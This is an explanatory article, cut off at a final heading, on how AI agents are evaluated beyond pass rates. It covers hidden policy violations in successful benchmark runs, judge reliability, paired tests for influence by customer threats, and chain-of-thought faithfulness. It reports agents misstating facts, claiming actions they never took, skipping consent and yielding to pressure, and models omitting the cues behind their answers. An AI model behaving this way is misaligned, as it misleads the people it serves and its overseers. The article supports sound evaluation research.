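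Rules worked better where the record contained useful history. In the banking tasks, the researchers replaced the general rule about moving money with one that fires only if the recipient has never appeared in earlier account data. The false alarm rate fell from 44% to 24%, while detection fell less, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false alarm rates are rough because they come from only 25 harmless banking runs. But across 700 harmless runs by many models, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms, and it couldn't add any because it fires only where the general rule does.

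Results also depend on how closely the rules fit the records. Kekatos et al. and Xiao et al. both tested their rules on R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records labeled safe or unsafe. The five general rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. ContrAgent caught 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of its alarms were correct. Contracts of this kind can also search messages for patterns of text. ContrAgent's contracts came from R-Judge's own list of risk types, so they might do worse on risks that aren't on that list. Both groups report that in most of the cases they missed, the harm lay in the meaning of a text.

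Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event so that a monitor can test rules about past events. The fields include the time, the object and recipient of the action, the state before and after, and an identifier for any approval. None of the three collections of agent records they examined had real timestamps, so they could test rules with time limits only on logs they had written themselves. In one of those logs, exporting data 12 hours after the owner's consent satisfied a 24-hour rule, and the same export 48 hours after consent violated it.

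Adding a field for approvals isn't always enough. Each AgentDojo run contains a single user message, which states the task at the start. An approval responds to something the agent has proposed, so the user could not have given one in these runs. In τ-bench, the simulated customer speaks about seven times per run. Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 recorded τ-bench runs and found explicit permission before the agent's change to the database in 52.5% of them. The permission was in the customer's messages, so a search of the tool names alone would have missed every case.

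## Rule violations found inside successful runs

Several research groups have looked for runs like run F, which broke the shop's rule and still passed. They go through the messages and tool calls in benchmark runs that passed and count how many of those runs broke a rule.

Cao and colleagues introduced the term *corrupt success* for such runs. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) distinguishes it from *false success*, in which an agent reports that it has finished a task but hasn't. A good outcome check catches a false success, because the required change is missing from the database, but it doesn't catch a corrupt success.

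### Procedure-Aware Evaluation

Cao and colleagues published their method, *Procedure-Aware Evaluation*, in March 2026. It divides an agent's actions into reading data, changing data and talking to the customer, and checks whether these are consistent with each other and with the company's policy. There are four such checks:

| Check | What the judge compares | Example of a failure in the shop |
|---|---|---|
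| Data faithfulness | Tool results and what the agent tells the customer | The tool returns $40 and the agent says $45 |
| Policy faithfulness | The policy and what the agent says about it | The agent invents a 90-day refund period |
| Policy compliance | The policy and what the agent does | The agent pays before checking eligibility, as in run F |
| Execution consistency | What the agent says it did and the calls it made | The agent announces a refund it never issued |

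Two more checks cover whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered every direct question. Each check gives a 1 or a 0, and so does the benchmark's own verdict on success. The *gated score* multiplies all seven:

gated score = success × data faithfulness × policy faithfulness × policy compliance × execution consistency × wishes respected × questions answered

A single zero therefore turns a success into a failure.

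Cao and colleagues applied this to GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3, which attempted each of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks four times. GPT-5 also acted as the judge and received the policy, the task's expected answer and the full transcript.

| Model and area | Success rate | Gated success rate | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% |
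| Kimi K2 Thinking, retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Mistral Large 3, retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3, airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% |

In retail, Mistral scored higher than Kimi on ordinary success but lower on the gated score. Gating had an even larger effect on reliability. GPT-5 passed 58% of the retail tasks in all four attempts, but only 24% in all four without a violation, which was the best gated result of the three models.

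Cao and colleagues then read all 131 airline runs that the judge had labeled corrupt and agreed with the label on 124 (95%). In one, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the account, which showed a regular membership, but transferred the customer to a human colleague with a note describing them as a Gold member. The database was unchanged, as the task required, so the run passed. The colleague could easily have paid compensation the customer wasn't entitled to.

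In another run, Kimi told a customer that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m. The customer had also asked for the refund to go to a travel certificate, and when that failed, Kimi switched to a gift card without asking. This run passed too, because Kimi had booked the right flights.

### What the corrupt runs did wrong

Many of these violations were false statements rather than forbidden actions. Misreported data and misstated policy made up 65% of Kimi's errors in the airline runs, 55% of Mistral's and 35% of GPT-5's. Actions that breached policy made up 30%, 24% and 35%, respectively. Telling a customer the wrong departure time can ruin their trip, but it is closer to an incomplete specification than to run F's failure, because a check on what the agent told the customer could have included the time. So the range of 27% to 78% doesn't measure how often agents take steps in a forbidden order.

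The benchmark itself may have required some of the forbidden actions. In one passing run, Mistral changed a flight's destination from LaGuardia to JFK, which the airline's policy doesn't allow. τ-bench compares the whole database with the expected one, so this run could pass only if the expected database also contained the change. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) reports that the expected answers to nine of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks conflict with the policy, so an agent has to break the policy to pass them. One of the nine involves a forbidden change of destination.

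The gated score also counts minor and serious violations the same. Kimi lost a success for saying that basic economy tickets can't be modified, without mentioning the exception for cabin upgrades. Mistral lost one for charging $209 after a customer agreed to pay $69. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest weighting violations by risk.

### AgentPex and the duplicate bookings

Procedure-Aware Evaluation gives the judge the whole policy, while *AgentPex*, a tool from Microsoft Research, first breaks the policy into separate rules. A language model reads the agent's instructions and tool descriptions and lists every rule they state explicitly (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, *Willful Disobedience*, 2026). For τ²-Bench's airline, it produced 68 rules about the agent's responses and 36 about the order of its steps. The model also predicts which tool calls the task will need. Several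 judges, all using GPT-5 mini, then score the run from 0 to 100 on different kinds of rules. The final score is a weighted average, capped at the lowest score on any kind of rule that AgentPex treats as critical.

In the paper's main example, a customer with seven flight reservations suspects that some are duplicates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks them up, finds the days with overlapping flights and, once the customer has chosen, cancels the right two. τ²-Bench gives the run full marks. AgentPex gives it 85, for three reasons:

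- The agent made subjective or overly polite remarks, such as telling the customer that the itinerary "now makes more sense".
- Four times, it wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the policy forbids.
- It didn't look up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations.

The third complaint is based on the steps that the language model had predicted, not on the airline's rules. Sharma and colleagues defend it because tool calls can fail silently. That is a good reason to write such a rule, but an agent can't disobey a rule it wasn't given. The final score of 85 is the score for responses, so the agent's friendly remarks limited the final score.

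Sharma and colleagues analyzed 424 τ²-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, all released in 2024 or 2025. Of the 58 Claude runs with full marks, 48 (83%) contained at least one rule violation. The most common violation, writing to the customer while calling a tool, accounted for 449 of the 723 recorded instances.

o4-mini never did this, and it had the best average score for following the prescribed order of steps: 80.6, compared with 63.7 for GPT-4.1 and 59.2 for Claude. But it was also the only one of the three that changed accounts without first verifying the customer's identity, which it did seven times. A bank choosing between these models would care much more about those seven cases than about the average.

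### A rule that almost every passing run broke

Xiao and colleagues show how much a single rule can affect the result. They used ContrAgent to score 4,464 recorded τ²-Bench runs against 37 rules, chosen because a program can check them from tool names, arguments and the order of calls. They then calculated *joint reliability*, the share of tasks on which all four attempts reached the right outcome without breaking any of these rules. For Claude 3.7, it was zero:

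| Area | Right outcome in all four attempts | Joint reliability, all 37 rules | Joint reliability without the rule on simultaneous messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 59.6% | 0% | 59% |
| Airline | 36.0% | 0% | 26% |
| Telephone company | 25.4% | 0% | 19% |

Between 97% and 99% of Claude's passing runs broke the rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. Without that rule, the gap in retail would almost disappear. Claude would then rank first there, because none of the other three models reached the right outcome in all four attempts on more than 52.6% of the tasks. In the other two areas, about a quarter of the tasks that Claude reliably completed still involved some other violation.

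Whether the zero matters depends on what the rule is for. If an agent writes "your refund is on its way" in the same message as the refund call and the call then fails, the customer may read a false promise that the rule would have prevented. If the agent writes "I'll cancel those two now", nobody is worse off. Companies that deploy agents could avoid the problem by changing their software or dropping the rule, which would raise Claude's score without changing its behavior.

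It can be hard to tell from a single run whether a rule is needed. τ²-Bench's policy requires agents to use a calculator tool, and AgentPex flagged Claude for adding $248 and $259 without it, though the answer, $507, was correct. The rule guards against errors like one in Cao and colleagues' airline runs, where Mistral told a customer that the total was $282 when the tool results implied $542. An agent that ignores the rule will still get the right total most of the time. Sharma and colleagues recommend that developers state which instructions are mandatory and which are only advice, since an ordinary prompt presents them all in the same way.

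ContrAgent's figures also leave out every rule that depends on facts in the company's database, so a run with no recorded violations may still have broken such a rule. The other models had problems that are harder to excuse. In 46% of its passing runs for the telephone company, o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage.

### Newer models and patients' consent

More capable models still break rules in successful runs. *BABA-Bench* (2026), published in October, tests agents that act on behalf of patients. Out of 1,974 runs, 921 achieved every required outcome, but 254 of those (28%) broke at least one procedural rule. In 164, the agent lacked a necessary permission, usually the patient's consent. In 126, it did or said something without evidence, and in 88 it took a prohibited action. (Some runs belong to more than one group.)

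These violations are harder to dismiss than a badly timed message because the consent rules protect patients' privacy. An agent that shares someone's records without permission has done harm even if it wins the appeal or books the appointment.

Claude Opus 5 achieved all the outcomes most often, in 81.6% of its runs, but it broke a rule in 36% of those successful runs. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the share was 14%. Kimi K3 ranked fourth on outcomes alone and tied for seventh when rule violations were also counted. The share of successful runs with a violation rose from 11% in the easiest settings to 45% in the hardest. Harder cases may contain more occasions to ask for permission, so this increase doesn't necessarily mean that agents get more careless under pressure.

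### How reliable are the judges?

Checking Xiao and colleagues' 37 rules requires no judgment, but deciding whether an agent described a policy fairly means interpreting what it said. Evaluators therefore rely on language models for this, and the models make two kinds of mistakes.

Cao and colleagues' review shows that false alarms had little effect on their airline results. About 5% of the flagged runs were clean, so correcting for them would lower GPT-5's corrupt share only from 27% to about 25%. But the review covered only flagged runs, so it can't show how many violations the judge missed. This matters especially for GPT-5, which judged its own runs. Its flags were about equally accurate for all three models, so there is no sign that it was unfairly harsh on the other two, but it could still have overlooked more of its own violations.

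Sharma and colleagues checked 13 violations reported by one of AgentPex's judges and found no false alarms. With so few cases, as many as 21% of the violations that the judge reports could still be false alarms, at 95% confidence. They also checked two runs that the judge had approved, which is far too few to estimate how many violations it misses.

Small error rates add up when there are many rules. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a violation of any given rule in 0.5% of clean runs, and its errors are independent. With the 104 airline rules, it would report at least one false violation in 41% of clean runs (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁴). A longer list of rules will almost always increase the share of runs with at least one reported violation, so that share is a poor way to compare two evaluations. AgentPex can also penalize the same act twice. If the model lists the rule on simultaneous messages under both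 responses and order of steps, one message lowers both scores.

A model's accuracy as a reviewer depends heavily on the question it is given. Kirgis and colleagues asked two models to find faulty τ-bench tasks and compared the answers with their own manual review. GPT-5 found 92% of the faulty tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 96%, but 34% of GPT-5's reports and 27% of Claude's were false alarms. Both models would be useful for choosing which tasks a person should check, but not for deciding alone which to discard.

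A judge can also become less reliable when its verdicts are used for training. *PROBE* (2026) trained a model to provoke policy violations in another agent, using a language model's verdicts as the reward. The paper reports over-optimization, in which a model gets better at earning the judge's approval than at the task the judge is supposed to measure.

### The dispute over grading steps

Anthropic considers grading a fixed sequence of steps too rigid, and Google considers it too rigid for complex tasks. *DynSTEER* (2026) makes the same criticism of evaluators that compare each run with a single reference path.

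The criticism holds for reference paths, but there are other ways to grade steps. Instead of a reference path such as "look up order 17, then refund $40", the shop could use a prohibition, "never refund an order before seeing that it is eligible", or a required checkpoint, "call the lookup tool for the order before refunding it".

| What the agent does | Reference path | Prohibition | Checkpoint |
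|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order, then refunds it (run A) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reads the customer's profile, looks up the order, then refunds it | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Finds the order in a daily list of eligible orders, then refunds it | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Refunds the order, then looks it up (run F) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The reference path rejects two reasonable runs along with run F. The prohibition rejects only run F and leaves the agent free to choose any other route. The checkpoint also rejects the run that used the daily list, which is too strict if the list is always accurate but sensible if an order can lose its eligibility during the day. Deciding which applies requires knowledge of the shop.

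An agent that does nothing, as in run D, satisfies every prohibition. Prohibitions are therefore useful only with a check that the task was done, which is why the gated score multiplies the two.

Checkpoints can allow for different ways of completing a step. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) wrote lists of yes-or-no questions for 20 research tasks. One task is to find how many points the drivers over 28 scored in a particular Formula One race. The agent must get the race results from a source, but it can use Wikipedia, a web browser, a document reader or a program. An agent that fails one question can still earn points on the others, and it loses more points for riskier omissions.

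On this task, GPT-4.1 found the right answer but broke only one requirement, by adding up the points itself instead of running code. That reduced its checklist score to 84 out of 100, though it would have been 92 if all questions had counted equally. GPT-4.1 mini followed the procedure almost perfectly and scored 97, but it misidentified some of the drivers and got the answer wrong. So a checklist can't replace a check of the result. Writing one also takes an expert, and Gritta and colleagues advise reviewing the questions regularly as tools change.

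A more radical objection is that "a win is a win", so an unexpected shortcut is just another sign of ability. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a success that depended on a shortcut may not be repeated after a small change in the model or its surroundings. This reply is good when people use the score as a forecast, but weaker when they need only a single finished product, such as a proof.

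The refund case is simpler. The shop asked for a refund *after* an eligibility check, so run F did not do what the shop asked. It matters whether a step is part of the task or only somebody's idea of how to do it. The eligibility check is in the shop's policy, but the second look at the cancelled flights was only in a language model's prediction.

### What pass rates had hidden

Reading the records can also change how researchers evaluate the benchmark. *Log analysis* is the systematic study of a run's inputs, execution and outputs, including the agent's instructions and the grader's decision. Kirgis and colleagues applied it to τ-bench's airline tasks with 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

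They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed. Besides the nine whose expected answers conflict with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had errors in the database, tools or grading. When they excluded all 25, the average share of tasks that a model passed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Those two averages imply that the models reliably passed only about 1.6% of the excluded tasks. Removing the tasks that nearly every model fails would double the score even if they were just difficult, so the conclusion depends on whether they are flawed. Kirgis and colleagues started from tasks with very low success rates and then checked each one by hand. An earlier review by Amazon researchers flagged 24 tasks, and 20 of them were among the 25, which supports their findings.

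The logs also contained evidence that agents with similar scores can fail in very different ways. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same reliability score, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. An outcome check should fail most of these runs, because the improper change appears in the database. But it gives the same zero to an agent that grants an improper refund as to one that gets nothing done.

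*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2026) ran 21,730 tests of agents on nine benchmarks. The logs showed agents booking flights with the wrong credit card. In eight cases on a web research benchmark, agents found the expected answer online, either in a published copy of the test data or in a paper.

Kapoor and colleagues also found that one of the agents supplied with τ-bench included worked examples to guide the model, and that some of these were tasks from the benchmark itself. No outcome check on an individual run could have revealed this. They discovered it only after paying for the runs, and had to discard that agent's results.

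## Whether the agent acted for the right reasons

The recorded actions in run G match those in run A, but in run G the agent would have paid even if order 17 had not been eligible, because the customer had threatened to complain.

When people say that an agent acted for the right reason, they can mean three different things:

- *Dependence on the relevant facts*: the agent paid because the order was eligible, and wouldn't have paid otherwise.
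- *Valid reasoning*: the steps that led the agent from the facts to its decision really do support the decision.
- *The intended aim*: the agent was trying to achieve what the shop wanted, and not something else that happened to require the same action.

Relying on the right facts, reasoning validly and having the right motive are separate conditions, and an agent can meet some without meeting the others. Suppose an agent reasons that the policy allows refunds only on eligible orders, that order 17 is eligible, and that the policy therefore requires a refund. The agent relies on the right fact and is trying to follow the policy, but its inference is invalid because an eligible order might still fail another condition, such as a deadline. Another agent might reason flawlessly about eligibility, but only because it expects an inspector to read the transcript.

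### Kant's shopkeeper and moral worth

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem since Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, points out that Kant never denied that the shopkeeper does the right thing. She distinguishes an action's *moral desirability*, which includes whether it is right, from its *moral worth*, which is how much praise or blame the agent deserves for it. Two people can give the same amount to charity, one out of compassion and the other on an accountant's advice. Their gifts may be equally desirable, but the two people don't deserve the same praise.

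Arpaly argues that the shopkeeper's honesty would seem accidental even in a world where some invisible hand made the profit motive always lead to right actions. On her view, he deserves no praise because he isn't responding to the reasons that make fair pricing right, not because the profit motive is unreliable.

Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, describe two main camps in this debate. One holds that an action has moral worth if the agent does it because it is right. The other, which includes Arpaly, holds that the agent must act because of the features that make it right. Arpaly supports her view with two cases:

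- Ron would like to kill Tamara but doesn't, because he wants to do the right thing. He believes that killing is wrong only when the victim is Jewish, and Tamara is Jewish. Ron acts from a desire to do right, but he deserves no praise, because Tamara's ethnicity has nothing to do with why killing her would be wrong.
- Huckleberry Finn, in Mark Twain's novel, helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. On Arpaly's reading, Huckleberry has come to see Jim as a person like himself and acts on that, so he deserves praise even though he condemns his own action. (If he were merely squeamish, she adds, he wouldn't.)

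Markovits (2010) takes a similar view in *Acting for the Right Reasons*. Her account of moral worth has implausible implications when combined with utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much well-being they produce. She counts this as an objection to utilitarianism.

A shop can learn from these cases without deciding whether a language model can deserve praise. Ron has the intended aim but relies on the wrong fact, like an agent that sincerely tries to follow the refund policy but has misunderstood whom it covers. Huckleberry relies on the right fact, but his own account of his action wouldn't reveal it. Neither of them should be judged by what he says about himself.

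### Properties that one run cannot settle

The claim that the threat made no difference depends on comparing the actual run with one in which the customer made no threat. Clarkson and Schneider call such a requirement a *hyperproperty*. It is a set of allowed systems, whereas a trace property is a set of allowed traces. One of their examples is the requirement that the average response time over all runs be under a second, so whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

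Another example is *noninterference*, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced as a rule about secrets. It requires that the commands of users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users can observe. Formally, for every trace the system must also have a trace with no secret inputs and the same public events. In the shop, the threat takes the place of the secret input and the refund decision takes the place of the public events:

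for every run t, there is a run u with the same order facts, no threat and the same refund decision

A monitor that reads only run t can't check this, because the answer depends on whether run u exists.

Linear temporal logic can't express such a rule either, because its formulas refer to one trace at a time. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced HyperLTL, which can refer to several traces at once. In that style, a stricter version of the shop's rule would be:

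for all finished runs t and u: if the order facts are the same in both, then t contains a refund exactly when u does

Two runs are enough to show a violation of this rule. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty *k-safety* if any violation can be shown with at most k runs, so this one is 2-safety. They prove that checking a k-safety hyperproperty is equivalent to checking an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side. The shop could therefore run two copies of the agent, give only one the threat, and have an ordinary monitor compare their decisions.

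Because a language model's output varies, an agent that ignores threats may still grant a refund in one run and refuse it in the next, which would break the stricter rule. The looser rule can be satisfied by an agent that threats strongly influence. Suppose an agent refunds ineligible orders 1% of the time without a threat and 99% of the time with one. Both decisions are possible with or without the threat, so the looser rule holds, although the threat nearly always determines the decision. A more useful rule would require the *probability* of a refund, given the facts of the order, to be the same with and without the threat.

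Clarkson and Schneider also warn that making a system more predictable can break a hyperproperty. Removing some of a system's possible traces can never break a trace property, but it can break a hyperproperty because that depends on the whole set of traces. Suppose an agent pays on 40% of ineligible orders when the customer makes no threat and on 60% when the customer makes one. If the shop then makes the agent always take the more likely decision, it will pay every customer with an ineligible order who makes a threat and no one else with such an order.

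### A paired test for the agent in run G

An evaluator can test for this by resetting the environment and changing one thing at a time:

1. Restore the database and the customer's messages from the start of run G.
2. Make four versions, in which order 17 is or isn't eligible and the customer does or doesn't threaten to complain.
3. Run the agent 30 times on each version and count the refunds.

For an agent that behaves as described in run G, the results would look like this:

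| | No threat | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Order 17 is eligible | 30 of 30 refunded | 30 of 30 refunded |
| Order 17 is not eligible | 0 of 30 refunded | 30 of 30 refunded |

A good agent would also produce the top row. An evaluator who only removed the threat from run G would see no change and might conclude that the threat had no influence. The fault appears only when the order is ineligible *and* the customer makes a threat, so the test has to vary both.

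An agent that refunded every order would score 30 in all four cells. It would satisfy noninterference because threats wouldn't affect its decisions, but eligibility wouldn't affect them either. The shop therefore needs to check both that eligibility changes the decision and that threats don't.

Even a clear result doesn't show which reason the agent acted on in run G. Eligibility and the threat were each enough for a refund, just as either fraud reviewer's block was enough to stop the order. The table shows what the agent tends to do in four situations, but finding out how it reached its decision in a particular run takes evidence about the process.

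Suppose the agent refunds an ineligible order in none of 30 runs without a threat and in six of 30 runs with one. If the threat had no effect, all six refunds would fall in the threat group only about 1.2% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence of an effect. Zero refunds in both groups would be less conclusive. By the rule of three, the true refund rate in each group could still be as high as about 10%, so the threat could have a small effect that these runs didn't detect.

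Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated this kind of test in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). In their system, one AI model looks for unexpected behavior in another model's responses, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find what causes it. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 responses, claiming that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9 when it actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. After the investigating model renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30 responses, so the original names had caused most of the errors. A complete investigation costs about one to two dollars.

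An edit can change more than the evaluator intends. Deleting the threat also makes the customer's message shorter and more polite, and either change could affect the agent. Replacing the threat with a neutral sentence of the same length would be a better comparison. Some behavior also shifts after almost any edit. Karvonen and colleagues mention a character in a generated story whose name changed from Sarah to Anna after minor edits to the prompt. They filtered out unstable and confounded cases before using their data for evaluation.

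The four versions of the refund request cover only one order and one threat. An agent might ignore a threat to complain but give in to a threat to sue, a bad review or a story about a sick child. It might also resist pressure over large refunds but not small ones, or behave differently when it recognizes a test. No number of matching pairs of runs proves noninterference, though a single pair can be evidence against it. Even a random sample of real conversations won't cover a kind of pressure that no customer has tried yet.

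### What written reasoning is worth as evidence

Most current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. In run G, this could settle whether the agent acted for the right reasons if the agent wrote that it would pay the refund regardless of what the lookup returned. But it could instead write that order 17 is eligible and that the policy permits a refund. Those statements would be true and the reasoning valid, but they would omit that the agent was going to pay anyway.

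Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out four criteria for a *faithful* chain of thought, meaning one that correctly describes what caused the answer:

- *Causal relevance*: changing a step would change the answer.
- *Causal dependence*: the answer results from the stated steps and not from some other factor.
- *Completeness*: the steps include every important cause.
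- *Soundness*: the steps follow the standards of good reasoning.

Soundness fits awkwardly in this list because a model that reasons badly and reports that reasoning accurately is still faithful, as Barez and colleagues partly acknowledge. It makes sense for the shop to separate two problems: a bad argument that the model reports accurately, and a good argument that played no part in the decision. Checking the logic of a transcript can detect only the first.

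In 2025 several groups tested whether models mention things that influenced them. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue pointing to one answer, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". They kept only the cases where the model switched to the suggested answer. Another model then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged that the cue had caused the switch, and merely repeating the cue didn't count.

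The experiment compared *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through problems at length, with ordinary ones:

| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside the suggested answer | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for the suggested answer | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |

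Models switched answers 1% to 5% of the time for no particular reason and about 10% to 30% of the time with a cue, so a few of the switches that Chua and Evans counted probably had nothing to do with the cue. In those cases the model had no influence to acknowledge, which makes the acknowledgment rates slightly too low. Chua and Evans also tested the cue closest to pressure from a customer, a follow-up in which the user said, "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" Hardly any model admitted that this had changed its answer.

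Chua and Evans suggest that training may explain why ordinary models did worse. Developers often train these models with *reward models*, which score the whole response, whereas DeepSeek-R1's training mainly rewarded correct final answers. When the researchers used GPT-4o as a stand-in for a reward model, it preferred responses that didn't mention the cue. This evidence is indirect because they had no access to the reward models developers actually used.

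Other tests gave different rates. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young then used the same six types of hint on 12 models with publicly available weights. Their acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. The method of classifying responses also affected the results, with three methods giving overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 responses.

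A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had recognized. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a shop that keeps only the messages to the customer would miss most of the acknowledgments.

A model may also fail to disclose a reason written in its own trace. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted thoughts into models' reasoning and, when the models changed their answers, checked whether they disclosed the inserted thoughts. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed plausible thoughts 35.3% of the time and extreme ones 5.1% of the time. So asking an agent afterwards why it paid is a poor substitute for reading its original reasoning.

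*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks, using unmodified questions with no planted hints. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning the mistake. The final answer is right, but anyone who followed the written steps would get a different one.

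### Is an unmentioned hint a false explanation?

These experiments may use too strict a standard for faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that they count every chain of thought that omits the hint as unfaithful. Doing so assumes that a model's internal computation can be turned neatly into a step-by-step story. An explanation can omit something and still be accurate about what it includes. Barez and colleagues accept that such tests can overstate the problem but consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness a serious risk.

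METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) supports a more optimistic view. METR gave models math problems too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were trivial, such as a note containing the answer. Others took several steps to decipher, so the model couldn't use them without writing something down. In 21,272 runs with the harder clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. A second model, which could see the reasoning but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't.

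METR had to use an unusual prompt to get the models to rely on the clues, which may have made them more open about using them. The result is also less reassuring for run G than for complicated schemes, because an agent can notice a threat without writing anything down. METR's detector also caught nearly all uses of trivial clues, but in those cases it had to distinguish a real solution to a hard problem from an answer with no work behind it. In run G, an honest justification takes one line, "the order is eligible", and the agent can write that line whatever its actual reason.

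Written reasoning is quick to read, and it is valuable evidence if it contains a reason the shop didn't want. The shop still has to run the paired test if it finds only good reasons. It can also test the reasoning directly by altering a step and letting the agent continue. If the agent has written "the order is eligible" and still pays after an evaluator changes this to "the order is not eligible", that step had little influence on the decision.

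Training models to explain themselves better has had limited success. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their own behavior. The models improved a lot and roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the same transcript. But a small model trained on data about a second model predicted the second model's behavior as well as the second model did. The researchers found no evidence that the models had special access to their own workings.

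### Why behavior does not determine an agent's aim

Suppose the shop somehow knew what its agent would do in every possible situation. It might still not know what the agent was trying to achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, developed this argument for machines that try to learn what people want by watching them. It has six steps:

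1. An agent's behavior is the product of a *reward function* R, which represents its goal, and a *planner* p, which turns the goal into actions and includes all the agent's mistakes and biases. The result is a *policy* π, which specifies what the agent does in every state. In symbols, p(R) = π.
2. An observer can learn π at most. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows it perfectly, so watching for longer wouldn't help.
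3. For every reward function, there is some planner that produces π. One such planner ignores the goal and always outputs π. Behavior alone therefore rules out no goal at all.
4. The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, meaning the pair (p, R) with the shortest description as a computer program. But any pair that produces π must contain enough information to reconstruct it, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself.
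5. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than π. One combines an empty goal with the planner that ignores goals. Another has the goal "do exactly what π does" and a planner that always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
6. For any pair (p, R), there is an opposite pair (−p, −R) that produces the same behavior. The planner −p reverses whatever goal it receives and then does what p would do, so the two reversals cancel out. Describing them takes very little extra code.

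An agent that refunds eligible orders and refuses the rest could want to follow the policy and be good at it, or it could want to break the policy and be so bad at this that it follows the policy every time. Neither explanation is much simpler than the other.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal arguments, that a sensible description of a person's goals and biases is more complex than the absurd ones. It has to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If they are right, preferring simpler descriptions would favor the wrong ones.

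The length of a program depends on the programming language, so someone could get around the result by designing a language in which the right pair has the code "0" and all others have extremely long codes. Armstrong and Mindermann admit this and restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which simple operations such as reversing a goal have short programs. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but to design one that gives the right answer, someone would already have to know that answer.

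Their solution is to add *normative assumptions*, assumptions about goals or rationality that observation can't supply. People constantly judge each other's aims and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. For instance, if we assume that agents are usually fairly good at getting what they want, we can rule out the agent that tries to break the policy and always fails. That assumption seems reasonable for an agent that completes difficult tasks.

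Checking outcomes doesn't fully settle whether an agent acted for the right reasons, because two competent agents with different aims can behave the same way in every test they are given. One may want customers with eligible orders to get their money back, while the other wants to follow whatever refund policy the shop has. They act alike until the shop stops allowing refunds on some of those orders. A test with a changed policy would separate them, and the shop presumably wants the agent that changes its behavior.

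Different explanations of a *complete* policy, however, never disagree about what the agent will do. An agent that wants to follow the refund policy and one that wants to break it but always fails would issue the same refunds. The difference matters if someone wants to help the agent reach its goal, which is what Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind. It also matters if the planner might change, because an upgrade that made both agents competent would leave one following the refund policy and the other breaking it.

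### Evidence from inside the model

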